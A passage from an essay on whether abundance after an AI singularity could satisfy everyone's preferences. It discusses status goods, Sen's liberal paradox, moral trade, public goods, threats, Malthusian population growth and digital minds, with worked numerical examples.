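None of these studies measures g directly, because they concern today's incomes, while g applies after abundance has met people's other wants. A reader of Manheim's essay expected the remaining desires to be mostly about status. Even if people's place in a general ranking accounted for only a tenth of their utility, the person at the bottom could be at most 90 per cent satisfied.

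### Status goods when other goods are cheap

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that people will compete more for status as machines meet their other needs. They argue that as the cost of anything a machine can do falls towards zero, the relative price of goods that depend on status, artificial scarcity or human attention will rise. Human involvement would become a luxury, so people would pay extra for a hand-knitted scarf because a person had spent hours on it, and for live theatre because the actors might forget their lines.

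*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) qualifies this. Its model has an automated good, a good in fixed supply and a third good that stands for everything else. If people value the fixed good and the third good equally, they spend the same amount on each. Total spending on the fixed good is then M − qX, where M is the resources available for the automated good and the third good, q is the price of the automated good and X is the quantity people buy. The price of the fixed good therefore rises only if total spending on the automated good, qX, falls.

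Suppose that M is 100, that people buy 60 units of the automated good at a price of 1, and that there are ten beachfront estates. People spend the remaining 40 on the estates, which cost 4 each. Machines then halve the price of the automated good. If people still buy 60 units, they spend 30 on them, and each estate costs 7. If they buy 140 units, they spend 70, and each estate costs 3. Catalini and colleagues' claim about relative prices holds either way, since an estate cost as much as 4 units of the automated good before and now costs as much as 14 or 6. But people would spend less on the estates in total if the lower price made them want many more automated goods.

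Song used AI tools extensively and says the authors still have to check the proofs by hand. The condition is easy to verify because it follows from people dividing what they have left in a fixed ratio. There are only ten estates at any price, so prices affect who gets one but not how many people can.

### Unique objects and places

Technology might ease some shortages that now seem permanent. Machines could build new beaches and grow perfect diamonds, but they can't make another painting by Rembrandt, because he would have to paint it himself. A copy accurate to the atom would satisfy someone who loves how a painting looks, but not someone who wants the canvas that Rembrandt touched, even if no test could tell the copy from the original.

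Taking turns can satisfy some of these wants if people live long enough. It would take about 900,000 years for eight billion people to each spend an hour alone with the same painting. That would satisfy people who only want to see the painting, but not two collectors who each want to keep it forever.

Holy sites are harder to share. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims both revere the Cave of the Patriarchs as the burial place of Abraham. They normally use separate parts of the building, and each community has the whole building to itself for ten days a year. This arrangement can satisfy people who want to pray there, but not anyone who wants the site to belong to one faith alone.

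Giving people separate places does not always resolve such disputes either. In the Indian city of Ayodhya, a crowd demolished a sixteenth-century mosque in 1992 on a site that many Hindus regard as the birthplace of the god Ram. In 2019 India's Supreme Court awarded the site to Hindus for a temple and ordered the authorities to provide five acres elsewhere for a new mosque. Five acres is ample for people who need somewhere to worship, but no amount of land elsewhere would satisfy those who want a mosque on the original site. The same problem arises when a neighbour and a developer disagree about one valley, or when people want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes.

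### Wishes about how others live

Many people also have wishes about how others live. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that such wishes can make individual freedom conflict with the rule that society should not choose an outcome when everybody prefers another, a result known as the liberal paradox. Sen illustrated it with a prudish man, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. After a singularity each man could have his own copy, but the paradox would remain.

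The prude would most like nobody to read the book. If one of them has to, he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to its influence. The lewd man would most like both of them to read it. If only one can, he would rather the prude read it, because the prude's discomfort would amuse him. Utilities between 0 and 1 can represent these rankings.

| Who reads the book | Prude's utility | Lewd man's utility |
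|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 |
| Only the prude | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Only the lewd man | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each man decides for himself what he reads. Whatever the lewd man does, the prude is better off not reading, because he gets 1 instead of 2/3 if the lewd man abstains and 1/3 instead of 0 if he doesn't. By the same reasoning, the lewd man always prefers to read. So only the lewd man reads, although both men would prefer that only the prude did. If society instead has only the prude read, it forces him to read a book he doesn't want to read. If it lets him refuse, nobody reads, and the lewd man will want to use his own right to read. Each possible choice violates either someone's freedom or the preference the two men share.

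The two men could sign a contract under which the prude reads and the lewd man does not. Each would then get 2/3, but each would have a reason to cheat. Sen objected that enforcing such a contract would mean checking what people read in private. Even with perfect enforcement, no row of the table gives both men more than 2/3, and printing more books would not change that.

If each man cared only about his own reading, the prude would not read the book, the lewd man would, and both would be fully satisfied. Dividing the universe into separate parts, as Nesov proposed, would help a prude who only wants to live among people with similar tastes, but not one who wants nobody anywhere to read the book.

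### Wishes that others suffer

Some people want others to be worse off. If a punisher's utility is 1 − V, where V is his victim's utility, then the two utilities always add up to 1, so they can't both exceed one half. Abundance may even make an envious person worse off, because the people he envies will have more.

Not every such wish comes from cruelty. In the discussion of Goetz's argument, one participant expected that a machine consulting everybody's wishes would find many people who wanted a dictator punished because he had killed their families. Some of them might be satisfied with a public trial or a confession, but others would want him to suffer. The dictator might want to keep his power over other people, and satisfying him would frustrate everyone who wanted to be free of him.

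### Leaving some preferences out

Several philosophers and economists have proposed that society ignore certain preferences. In 1977 the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued for excluding antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought the reason to help people get what they want is general goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require us to help them hurt another.

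The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a broader distinction between personal preferences, about what one has or does oneself, and external preferences, about what others should have or do. He argued that counting external preferences gives some people more than their fair share of influence. Suppose that in a town of 110 people, 40 want a pool to swim in and 50 want a theatre to attend. The other 20 would use neither, but support the pool because they think plays are immoral. More people want the theatre for themselves, but the pool wins by 60 votes to 50 because the swimmers benefit from the other 20 people's opinion about how others should live.

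Dworkin's rule resolves Sen's example because it removes each man's preference about what the other reads. But it also removes kind wishes, such as a mother's wish that her children do well and the altruist's wish for a universe full of happy beings.

Harsanyi's rule would keep those wishes, but applying it requires judging people's motives. A widow who wants her husband's murderer punished may be moved by malice, a sense of justice or both. The pianist wants to beat everyone else, but she may wish them no harm. The rule may not resolve Sen's example either, since the prude may sincerely believe that he is protecting the lewd man.

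Excluding preferences also changes what counts as success. Suppose half of the punisher's utility depends on his own comfort and half on his victim's suffering. If society ignores the second half, he counts as fully satisfied when he and his victim both live in comfort, even though he is only half satisfied by his own preferences. Premise 4 might be true of the preferences that remain, but the question was about the preferences people actually have.

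Harsanyi and Dworkin could accept this, because they were asking which preferences deserve weight, and neither promised to satisfy them all. There is a good case for ignoring the punisher's wish, since satisfying it would mean torturing someone for his benefit. But he would still want his victim to suffer, so his preference would remain unsatisfied.

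## Wants about the whole universe

Some people have wishes about everything that exists, unlike the punisher, whose wish concerns a single victim. The altruist wants as many happy beings as possible, wherever they live. A conservationist might want the galaxies to stay as nature made them, and a doctor might want nobody anywhere to suffer. An equal division of the universe would give each of these people control of one small part, although they care about all of it.

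### Why an equal share disappoints them

On his own, the altruist gets only an eight-billionth of what he wants from an equal share of the universe. He does better if other people have the same ideal, because he doesn't mind who creates the happy beings, whereas a collector of stars gains nothing from another collector's stars. If one person in a thousand agrees with the altruist, and all eight million of them use their shares in the same way, they fill a thousandth of the universe and each gets a thousandth of what they want. They would still have to control 99 per cent of the universe to be 99 per cent satisfied.

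The conservationist is in the same position, and her goal also conflicts with the altruist's, since a galaxy can't be both untouched and full of happy beings. The fraction of galaxies that the altruist fills and the fraction that stays wild can't add up to more than 1, so at most one of the two can get more than half of what they want.

The doctor may be even harder to satisfy if she wants nobody anywhere to suffer. Suppose each of eight billion owners has only a one-in-a-billion chance of letting someone suffer in their part of the universe, and these chances are independent. The chance that nobody suffers is then (1 − 10⁻⁹) to the power of eight billion, or about one in 3,000. If she instead wants as little suffering as possible, every owner who prevents some brings her closer to her goal.

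A few people with wishes like these can use up any surplus. Suppose almost everyone is as easy to satisfy as the woman who wants a long life, and a billionth of the universe is enough for all of them. If the altruist and the conservationist are the only people who want the rest, they each get half of it on average. If ten people want all the galaxies for ten incompatible purposes, the average falls to a tenth.

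### Moral trade

People who disagree about what the universe should be like can often do better through moral trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) illustrates this with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about much more, and both think the world is better for it.

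People can trade even when they take opposite sides on an issue. Rebecca plans to give 1,000 dollars to a charity that campaigns for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give 1,000 dollars to one that campaigns for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would rather give the money to Oxfam, which fights poverty. The deal can work even if they disagree about which campaign is more effective. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each expects the two gifts together to help their side as much as a single 500-dollar gift would. Both should then prefer giving the 2,000 dollars to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign.

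Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the idea to a contest for control of the future between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would eliminate most wild habitats because the animals in them suffer. Each side has an even chance of winning complete control. Each values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the contest is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. In a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Each side might value that guaranteed outcome at 60.

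Tomasik made up these numbers, but they are realistic in that the compromise beats a fight while leaving both sides well short of 100. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, gives a general reason for this. Someone who likes blueberries is lucky if other people prefer raspberries, because that leaves more blueberries to trade for. A moral trader, however, thinks the people she trades with are wrong. Trade can bring the world closer to her ideal, but she would be better off if everyone shared her beliefs and she had nobody to trade with.

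Some people would refuse a compromise. Tomasik imagines someone who wants to build one enormous happy brain and values it in proportion to the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give that person a quarter of the maximum value, while a coin flip for all of it would give half the maximum on average. He thinks such people are rare. A coin flip can't satisfy both sides, because the loser gets nothing.

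Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to test whether people would accept moral trades. Large majorities were open to trades between supporters of opposing parties, and smaller majorities to trades between opponents on abortion. People with stronger views were less willing, which is a bad sign for trades about the universe, because those would have to include the people who care about it most. Participants' main worry was that the other side would cheat, and their second objection was to treating their beliefs as something to sell. Tomasik writes that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them more stubborn, although they may exchange it for something else they hold sacred.

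Ord also thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul avoids meat when she isn't there, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway, which a contract can't guarantee. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect superintelligent machines to make unbreakable contracts possible, and to find and arrange trades at very little cost. Such contracts would prevent cheating, but the owner of a galaxy who had always meant to leave it wild could still pretend otherwise and ask the conservationist for payment.

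Distance would make some agreements hard to check. Tomasik calculates that if representatives were sent as radio signals from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, they would need 110 million years to reach a meeting at its centre and send back the result. He therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before the first ships leave.

### When the two sides want different resources

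Trade comes closest to satisfying everyone when people don't want the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people would be content with a free, happy and prosperous civilisation of a familiar kind. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who think the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take every other galaxy within reach. The majority would then have nearly everything it wanted, and the utilitarians would give up about one galaxy in 20 billion.

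Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same stock of resources can almost fully satisfy both. In the Milky Way example, the two groups achieve this by dividing the territory. Two groups could also share the same territory if they found a use for it that pleased both. A hedonist, who cares only about pleasure, and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are very happy and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good.

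They expect some of today's reasons for trade to weaken. For example, investors often trade because they disagree about the future, and superintelligent advisers might settle many of those disagreements. But people could still differ about where and how soon they want resources. They might also have different attitudes to risks that no adviser can remove, such as arriving in a distant galaxy and finding that aliens already live there.

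*Stratified Utopia* (2025), an essay about dividing the universe in this way, includes a simple calculation. One side has mundane values, such as family life, parties and the admiration of friends, and cares mostly about resources near Earth. The other has exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, and cares mostly about distant galaxies. Let x be the fraction of the nearby resources that goes to the exotic side, and y the fraction of the distant ones. Each side values its favourite resources 100 times as much as the others, so the utilities are

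mundane side: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic side: x + 100y.

If the two sides split everything evenly, each gets 50 from its favourite resources and 0.5 from the others, or 50.5 in total. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100. The most either side could get is 101, so specialising raises each side's satisfaction from 50 to 99 per cent.

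The result depends on how much the two sides' tastes differ. If each side valued its favourite resources only ten times as much as other resources, specialising would leave both at 91 per cent. If each valued them only twice as much, both would be at 67 per cent. The example also has only two sides. If two exotic groups with incompatible ideals split the distant galaxies evenly, each would get 50 out of 101, however happy the people near Earth were.

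The essayist puts the chance of something like this arrangement at about 5 per cent, from four rough estimates:

- a 75 per cent chance that resources go to whoever values them most, whether through markets, bargaining or war;
- a 50 per cent chance that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence at the time of the division;
- a 45 per cent chance that the two still want different resources at that time;
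- a 30 per cent chance that the arrangement lasts.

Multiplying these gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.3, or about 0.05. The essayist calls this multiplication naive and says the estimates could easily change. Only the 45 per cent is about whether people's wants are compatible; the others are about whether the division would happen and last. Some wants, such as attachments to holy sites, will probably stay near Earth, but others might spread. Someone with modest tastes might tell a machine to make as much money as possible, and it would then compete for galaxies its owner never cared about. People who talked to superintelligent machines for long enough might also stop believing that the here and now is special.

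One reader of the essay objected that some people's ideals are intolerable to each other. One person may see the natural world as a hell of suffering, while another would find it torture to live in an environment run entirely by AI. The essayist replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the total amount, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. The essayist had no good answer for someone who cares only about whether there is any suffering on Earth, but thought such people were rare. The reader answered that people at both extremes do exist, so somebody must lose. The reader is right that not everyone could be satisfied, because even a few people with incompatible ideals are enough to prevent it.

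### When both sides want everything

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to help much less when both sides have linear preferences, care about the far future as much as the present, and want something very particular. Suppose two such groups own equal numbers of galaxies. If each uses its own galaxies in its favourite way, each gets half of its maximum possible value. If they instead fill all the galaxies with a hybrid good that each group values at a fraction h of its favourite use, each gets h of its maximum. The hybrid good is therefore worth choosing only if h is above one half, and it almost fully satisfies both groups only if h is close to 1.

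With n groups of equal size, a hybrid good is worth choosing if h is above 1/n. This threshold falls as n grows, but each additional group makes it harder to find a single use of resources that all of them value highly.

Happy and wise beings might have a high h, if wisdom takes few resources away from happiness. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives a reason to expect a low h in many other cases. It argues that the best use of a given amount of matter is probably far better than almost any other use. If a group cares most about one exact kind of experience, minds built to have that experience and also to please another group may be worth only a hundredth as much to it as minds built for that experience alone. Two such groups would do better to keep their own galaxies.

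Part of the evidence for this is a survey in which more than half of respondents rated the most intense experience of their lives as at least twice as intense as the second most intense. This evidence is weak because people's memories may be a poor guide to minds that nobody has built yet.

Having similar views may not make trade easier. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no single act of worship would serve both gods. Altruists could have the same problem. If one thinks the best lives are brief moments of bliss in tiny artificial minds, and another thinks they are long human lives, neither will see much value in how the other uses their galaxies.

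Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in a hundred were an altruist, about one in ten people with linear preferences would be an altruist. The other nine might want to collect galaxies or build monuments to themselves, and the altruists would have to compete with them.

### Paying for something that everyone values a little

People with linear preferences can gain much more from trade if they share even one weak wish. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Anyone who wants such a thing benefits if it exists, no matter who paid for it.

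Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. A galaxy of flourishing civilisations is worth 1 unit to everyone, while a galaxy of an owner's copies is worth 1,000 units to that owner.

If everyone chooses copies, each owner's utility is therefore 1,000. If everyone chooses flourishing civilisations, there are a million galaxies of them, and each owner's utility is 1,000,000. Each owner is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, despite giving up the thing they value most. In general, if N owners value the private good k times as much as the shared one, switching to the shared one multiplies each owner's utility by N/k, so they gain only if N is greater than k.

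The difficulty is that each owner would do even better if everybody else paid. The table gives one owner's utility.

| The owner's choice | All the others fund the shared good | All the others fund copies of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Shared good | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Copies | 1,000,999 | 1,000 |

Whatever the others do, the owner gains 999 by choosing copies. If everyone reasons this way, everyone ends up with 1,000 instead of a million. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and governments usually solve it with taxes, which force everyone to contribute.

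Forethought's researchers at first hoped that people with superintelligent advisers could solve the problem through voluntary contracts, but they found this surprisingly hard. An owner might even alter her mind so that she no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to pay for it. Social pressure can work in a community of a few thousand people, but probably not among millions. The problem weakens Nesov's plan, which relies on voluntary trade. Forethought prefers to spread power widely and have a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. The conservationist might then have to pay for cities in galaxies she wanted to keep wild.

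Forethought also describes a solution that needs no government. The universe may contain vast numbers of people who reason alike but can never meet. Whether one of them funds the shared good or free-rides is evidence that the others are doing the same. Someone who treats such evidence as a reason to act won't free-ride. This works only for people who accept that way of making decisions and believe that enough others reason as they do.

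A thousandfold gain can still leave people far from satisfied. An owner who could fill all one million galaxies with copies would have a utility of 1,000 × 1,000,000, or a billion. Each owner gets a millionth of that by acting alone and a thousandth when everyone funds the shared good, which is still far below 99 per cent.

The gain from coordination also depends on whether people would spend more on shared goods if these became cheaper. Some may spend a fixed fraction of their resources on them whatever the price. Coordination would in effect make the shared good a million times cheaper for each owner, but someone who always gives 2 per cent would still give 2 per cent. Forethought notes that people today often behave like this, since they rarely give a much larger part of their income when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought.

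Spreading ownership more widely can satisfy more people's private wants while reducing spending on the shared good. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each owner uses up to ten units for themselves before spending anything on the shared good. A single owner would spend 90 units on it, five equal owners would spend 50 between them, and ten would spend nothing.

People may also prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. Suppose that among ten billion people there are a billion nationalists, each of whom values a unit of benefit to their nation at 0.01 and a unit of benefit to everyone at 0.0001. If the nationalists all give one unit to their nation, each gains 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million. If all ten billion people give one unit to benefit everyone, each nationalist gains only 1 million. If people have no wishes in common, they have nothing to fund together.

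### Moral views with and without a ceiling

How much of the universe a person's moral view calls for depends partly on whether that view puts an upper limit on value. *No Easy Eutopia* compares moral views by how easily humanity could reach a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

If value is unbounded and linear, a near-best future is hard to reach. A superb civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. People would have to use most of the reachable galaxies in nearly the best way. Someone with this view would also prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of a wonderful civilisation confined to the solar system. Many people would find this fanatical, which is one reason to think value has a ceiling.

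A ceiling on the value of the whole universe may make little difference to how someone wants humanity's resources used, because distant aliens may already have created an enormous amount of value. Suppose the value of a universe with T units of happiness is T/(T + 1). In an empty universe, the first unit adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.17. In a universe that already contains 1,000 units, the second new unit adds 99.8 per cent as much as the first. Someone who counts the aliens' happiness would therefore treat humanity's resources almost as a person with linear preferences would, and want nearly all of them used.

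The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. People with this view are much easier to satisfy, because one excellent civilisation might bring them most of the way to the maximum. But it matters how they weigh good things against bad ones. Let g be the number of star systems full of happy lives, and b the number full of misery. Someone who counts the two separately might value the future at

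g/(g + 1) − b/(b + 1),

while someone who first subtracts one from the other might value it at

(g − b)/(g − b + 1), when g is greater than b.

If people settle all of the roughly 10²² stars within reach and one system is full of misery, the future is worth about 1 − 1/2, or half the maximum, by the first formula and almost the maximum by the second. The first person is nearly as demanding as the doctor who wants no suffering at all, but for a different reason. For this person, more happiness soon adds little value, while the first system full of misery takes away a great deal.

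*No Easy Eutopia* concludes that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy, and that the main exception is a view that subtracts bad from good and puts a low ceiling on value. It finds this exception implausible because, on this view, if millions of miserable galaxies exactly cancelled out millions of happy ones, adding an excellent civilisation around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

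But an implausible view can still be somebody's preference. A man who wants humanity to flourish in one galaxy, and doesn't much mind what happens elsewhere, has a preference that is easy to satisfy. It is unclear how many people are like him. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend reserving at least a small fraction of all resources for easily satisfied views, because this would bring the people who hold them close to their ideal while leaving almost as much for everyone else.

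### Threats

Nesov's claim that everyone does at least as well by trading as under an equal division holds only if nobody can make threats. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob could turn down a trade and keep what he had, but if he refuses to give in to a threat, Alice may carry it out. Either way, the world is likely to end up worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed.

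Wishes about the whole universe make people especially vulnerable to threats. The woman who wants a long life only has to protect herself, but the doctor cares about suffering everywhere, so anyone who owns a galaxy could pressure her from far away by threatening to cause suffering there.

A threat that someone carries out can destroy much more value than the same resources could have created. Suppose the altruist thinks that one unit of misery is as bad as 100 units of happiness are good. If 99 per cent of the universe is full of happiness and people use the other 1 per cent to carry out threats, its value to him is 0.99 − 100 × 0.01, or −0.01, so he would prefer an empty universe. For someone who counts good and bad separately, with a low cap on each, a threat carried out in a single star system could destroy half the maximum value.

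Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out, because people who are unwilling to make them may lose most of their resources to people who are willing. Cooperation could also give a group a shared weakness, since someone could threaten all its members at once with something they all dislike. Forethought doubts that cooperation would leave the members worse off on balance by their own standards, but it might be bad for people who care mainly about preventing suffering.

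A law could ban threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would agree to a system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. They say they have not studied the problem closely. Researchers have published little about it, partly because discussing threats may make them more likely.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if people could prevent such threats, compromise would produce a mostly-great future on every kind of moral view they consider except the linear ones. If even a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, they think a mostly-great future is likely only on views that limit how good a future can be, subtract bad from good and don't give the bad much extra weight. They therefore think people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice.

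## How many there would be to satisfy

The altruist wants a universe full of happy beings, and each of those beings may have wants of its own. If he got his wish, there would be far more minds to satisfy. The argument from abundance rules this out with premise 5, the assumption that the number of claimants does not grow with the resources.

### The Malthusian argument

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall until people can barely live on them. In *The End of Suffering?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies this reasoning to the world after a singularity. When a student told him he was worried that a singularity would abolish suffering and make life pointless, Aaronson replied that suffering would always exist, because population would grow exponentially until any amount of resources was scarce again.

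Suppose everyone starts with 100 billion stars, and the population doubles every 30 years while the number of stars stays the same. Each doubling halves the average share, which falls to one star after about 37 doublings, or 1,100 years.

A larger stock would not delay scarcity for long. The table shows how soon each person's equal share would fall to 100 watts, roughly the power a human body uses, if a population of eight billion doubled every 30 years.

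| Energy source | First share per person (watts) | Doublings until 100 watts each | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 49 | 1,500 |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10²⁷ | 85 | 2,600 |
| The reachable universe | 5 × 10³⁶ | 115 | 3,500 |

The reachable universe gives off 10²⁰ times as much light as the Sun, but all that light would support the growth for only another 2,000 years.

*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, objects that exponential growth is certain to outrun resources only if it has infinite time, which nobody should assume. Growth could stop for many reasons within a thousand years, so Malthus's argument shouldn't be treated as a law of history. But the argument doesn't need infinite time, because even if there were 100 billion stars per person, population growth of 1 per cent a year would reduce that to one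 star per person in about 2,500 years.

Kaj Sotala, a reader of Aaronson's essay, replied that scarcity need not cause suffering, because it might be possible to create minds that feel mildly good even when starving. This answers Aaronson's point about suffering, but a starving mind that feels fine may still want food, and that preference would remain unsatisfied.

### Why expansion cannot keep up

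The table assumes that people already have all the energy within reach, but they would have to travel to get most of it. Even a ship moving at the speed of light would cross only a small part of the Milky Way in 3,500 years.

As Sandberg and Manheim noted, an expanding civilisation's resources grow at most with the cube of the time t. If its population doubles every d years, the share per person is proportional to

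t³ / 2^(t/d).

This share rises at first, because a young civilisation's territory grows very quickly in percentage terms. It peaks at t = 3d/ln 2, about 4.3 doubling times, and then falls permanently. With a doubling time of 30 years, the peak comes after 130 years. Between year 130 and year 1,300, resources grow a thousandfold and the population grows 550 billionfold, so the average share shrinks by a factor of 550 million.

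Slower population growth only postpones the peak. If the population doubled once every million years, the share would start to fall after 4.3 million years. To keep the share constant, population growth would have to keep slowing, to 0.3 per cent a year after a thousand years and 0.0003 per cent after a million. Another of Aaronson's readers, Sune Jakobsen, pointed out that the same problem would arise in an infinite universe with a speed limit, because people could still reach only a limited part of it by any given time. In the actual universe, the expansion of space eventually puts new galaxies out of reach.

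### Minds that can copy themselves

Human populations grow slowly because pregnancy and childhood take time. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considers what would happen if people could "upload" themselves by building a computer model of their brain that behaves like the original. An upload could make an adult copy of itself, with all its skills, as soon as a computer was available to run it. The population could then grow as fast as factories could make the hardware, provided someone paid for it.

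Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as she expects its life to be worth living. Suppose lawyers earn $200,000 a year and she thinks life is worth living on $10,000. She could keep accepting offers until competition from her copies had driven lawyers' pay down to $10,000. A copy could borrow the money for its own computer and repay it from its wages. Even if most uploads refused to be copied, a few willing ones would be enough to lower everyone's pay.

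A reviewer of one of Hanson's later books for Econlib, an economics website, called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but thought it would finally apply once people could copy minds like software. The speed of copying supports this view. Hanson suggested in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the economy might double every two weeks after another transition like the Industrial Revolution, though this guess is very uncertain because he based it on only a few past transitions. If a population of copies grew that fast, 37 doublings would take less than a year and a half. The copies would run out of nearby energy long before a ship could reach another galaxy.

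Hanson's mechanism depends on wages, and he was describing a world in which nobody had built human-level artificial intelligence. After a singularity, machines would presumably do legal work better than any upload, so a copied lawyer might not earn enough to pay for her electricity. She could then make only as many copies as her wealth could support. But the machines could copy themselves too, and if they have preferences that count, the argument applies to them.

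### When people want descendants

Limiting the number of new minds would frustrate anyone who wants a great many descendants. A woman who wants two children is easy to satisfy, but someone who wants as many copies of himself as possible has a linear preference, like the collector who wants to own stars. Unlike a star, an exact copy would have preferences too, and would start out with the same wish for more copies.

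Suppose one mind wants to make k copies of itself, and each copy also wants to make k copies. If N minds ever exist, N − 1 of them are copies. Each satisfied mind made k of those copies, so at most (N − 1)/k minds can be satisfied. If each mind wants ten copies, fewer than a tenth of them can be satisfied. A larger universe could hold more satisfied minds, but they would still be fewer than a tenth of the total.

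Similar arithmetic applies to human families. If every couple wants four children and each person has one partner, at most half of the people who ever live can have that many. If every couple wants only two, almost everyone can, because only the last generation has to miss out.

Making copies can also reduce other people's shares. If every mind is entitled to an equal share, someone who makes eight billion copies of himself in a world of eight billion people halves everybody else's share. He and his copies then hold half of everything. Even someone with no desire for copies would have a reason to make them, or at least to match the number other people make.

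### Super-beneficiaries

Digital minds might also have stronger claims than people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a super-beneficiary if it is far more efficient than any human at turning resources into wellbeing, and a super-patient if it has a higher moral status than a human. A super-patient's interests would count for more than a human's even if they were no stronger. Philosophers disagree about whether super-patients are possible, since some think that humans already have the highest possible status.

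Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could get more wellbeing than people do from the same resources. They could need less energy, for example. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands or millions of times faster than people. At a million times human speed, a mind would experience three hundred years in less than three hours. Designers could also make digital minds feel pleasure more often or more intensely, without the boredom that limits human enjoyment.

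Not all super-beneficiaries would make joint satisfaction harder. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants only that there be at least fourteen stars, and another that wants only that someone press a red button once. A trillion minds of the first kind would already have what they wanted. Premise 5 would be false because there would be far more claimants, but everyone could still be satisfied. A mind that wanted as much experienced time as possible would be much harder to satisfy. It could use extra hardware to run faster, and its experienced time would increase almost linearly with the hardware until its speed approached the limits of technology.

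*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individual claims with collective ones. They define a super-beneficiary as a single being that benefits more than any human could, but one of their nine routes to becoming one is rapid reproduction, which increases only digital minds' collective claim. This matters for premise 5 because digital minds could use up a shared income even if none of them had a stronger claim than a human.

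If a government pays every mind an equal income to make up for lost jobs, the payment falls as digital minds multiply, until people can't live on it, although it may still support a digital mind. If the government instead counts everyone's benefit equally and spends each dollar where it does the most good, Shulman and Bostrom expect most of the money to go to the minds that are cheapest to run, since the same sum might give one of them a year of life and a human only a day. Digital minds could also outvote people and change property rules.

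Whether everyone's preferences could be satisfied therefore depends on who counts as someone. A world of eight billion people and 10²⁰ digital minds could satisfy more than 99.999 per cent of its inhabitants even if every human starved. If only humans count, the digital minds' wishes matter only to the extent that some human cares about them. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar exclusions to justify oppressing other people and abusing animals. It would be especially awkward to exclude an uploaded woman who still wants a long and healthy life, because the same preference counted when she had a body.

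### Whether people would have few descendants

In the two centuries after Malthus, the economy grew faster than he had expected and population grew more slowly, because people in rich countries began to have far fewer children (Bostrom 2009). When Bostrom was writing, world population was growing by just over 1 per cent a year, while the economy had grown by an average of about 3 per cent a year over the previous three decades.

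If families stayed small, the number of people could remain limited even if nobody died. Suppose eight billion immortal people have an average of 1.5 children per couple, and so do all their descendants. Each generation is then three-quarters the size of the one before, and the total number of people, in billions, approaches

8 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 8/(1 − 0.75) = 32.

If couples averaged two children, each generation would add eight billion people, but this growth is linear, and an expanding civilisation's resources could outpace it for a long time. The calculation assumes that couples average 1.5 children over their whole lives, but people who lived for ten thousand years might raise a new family every century.

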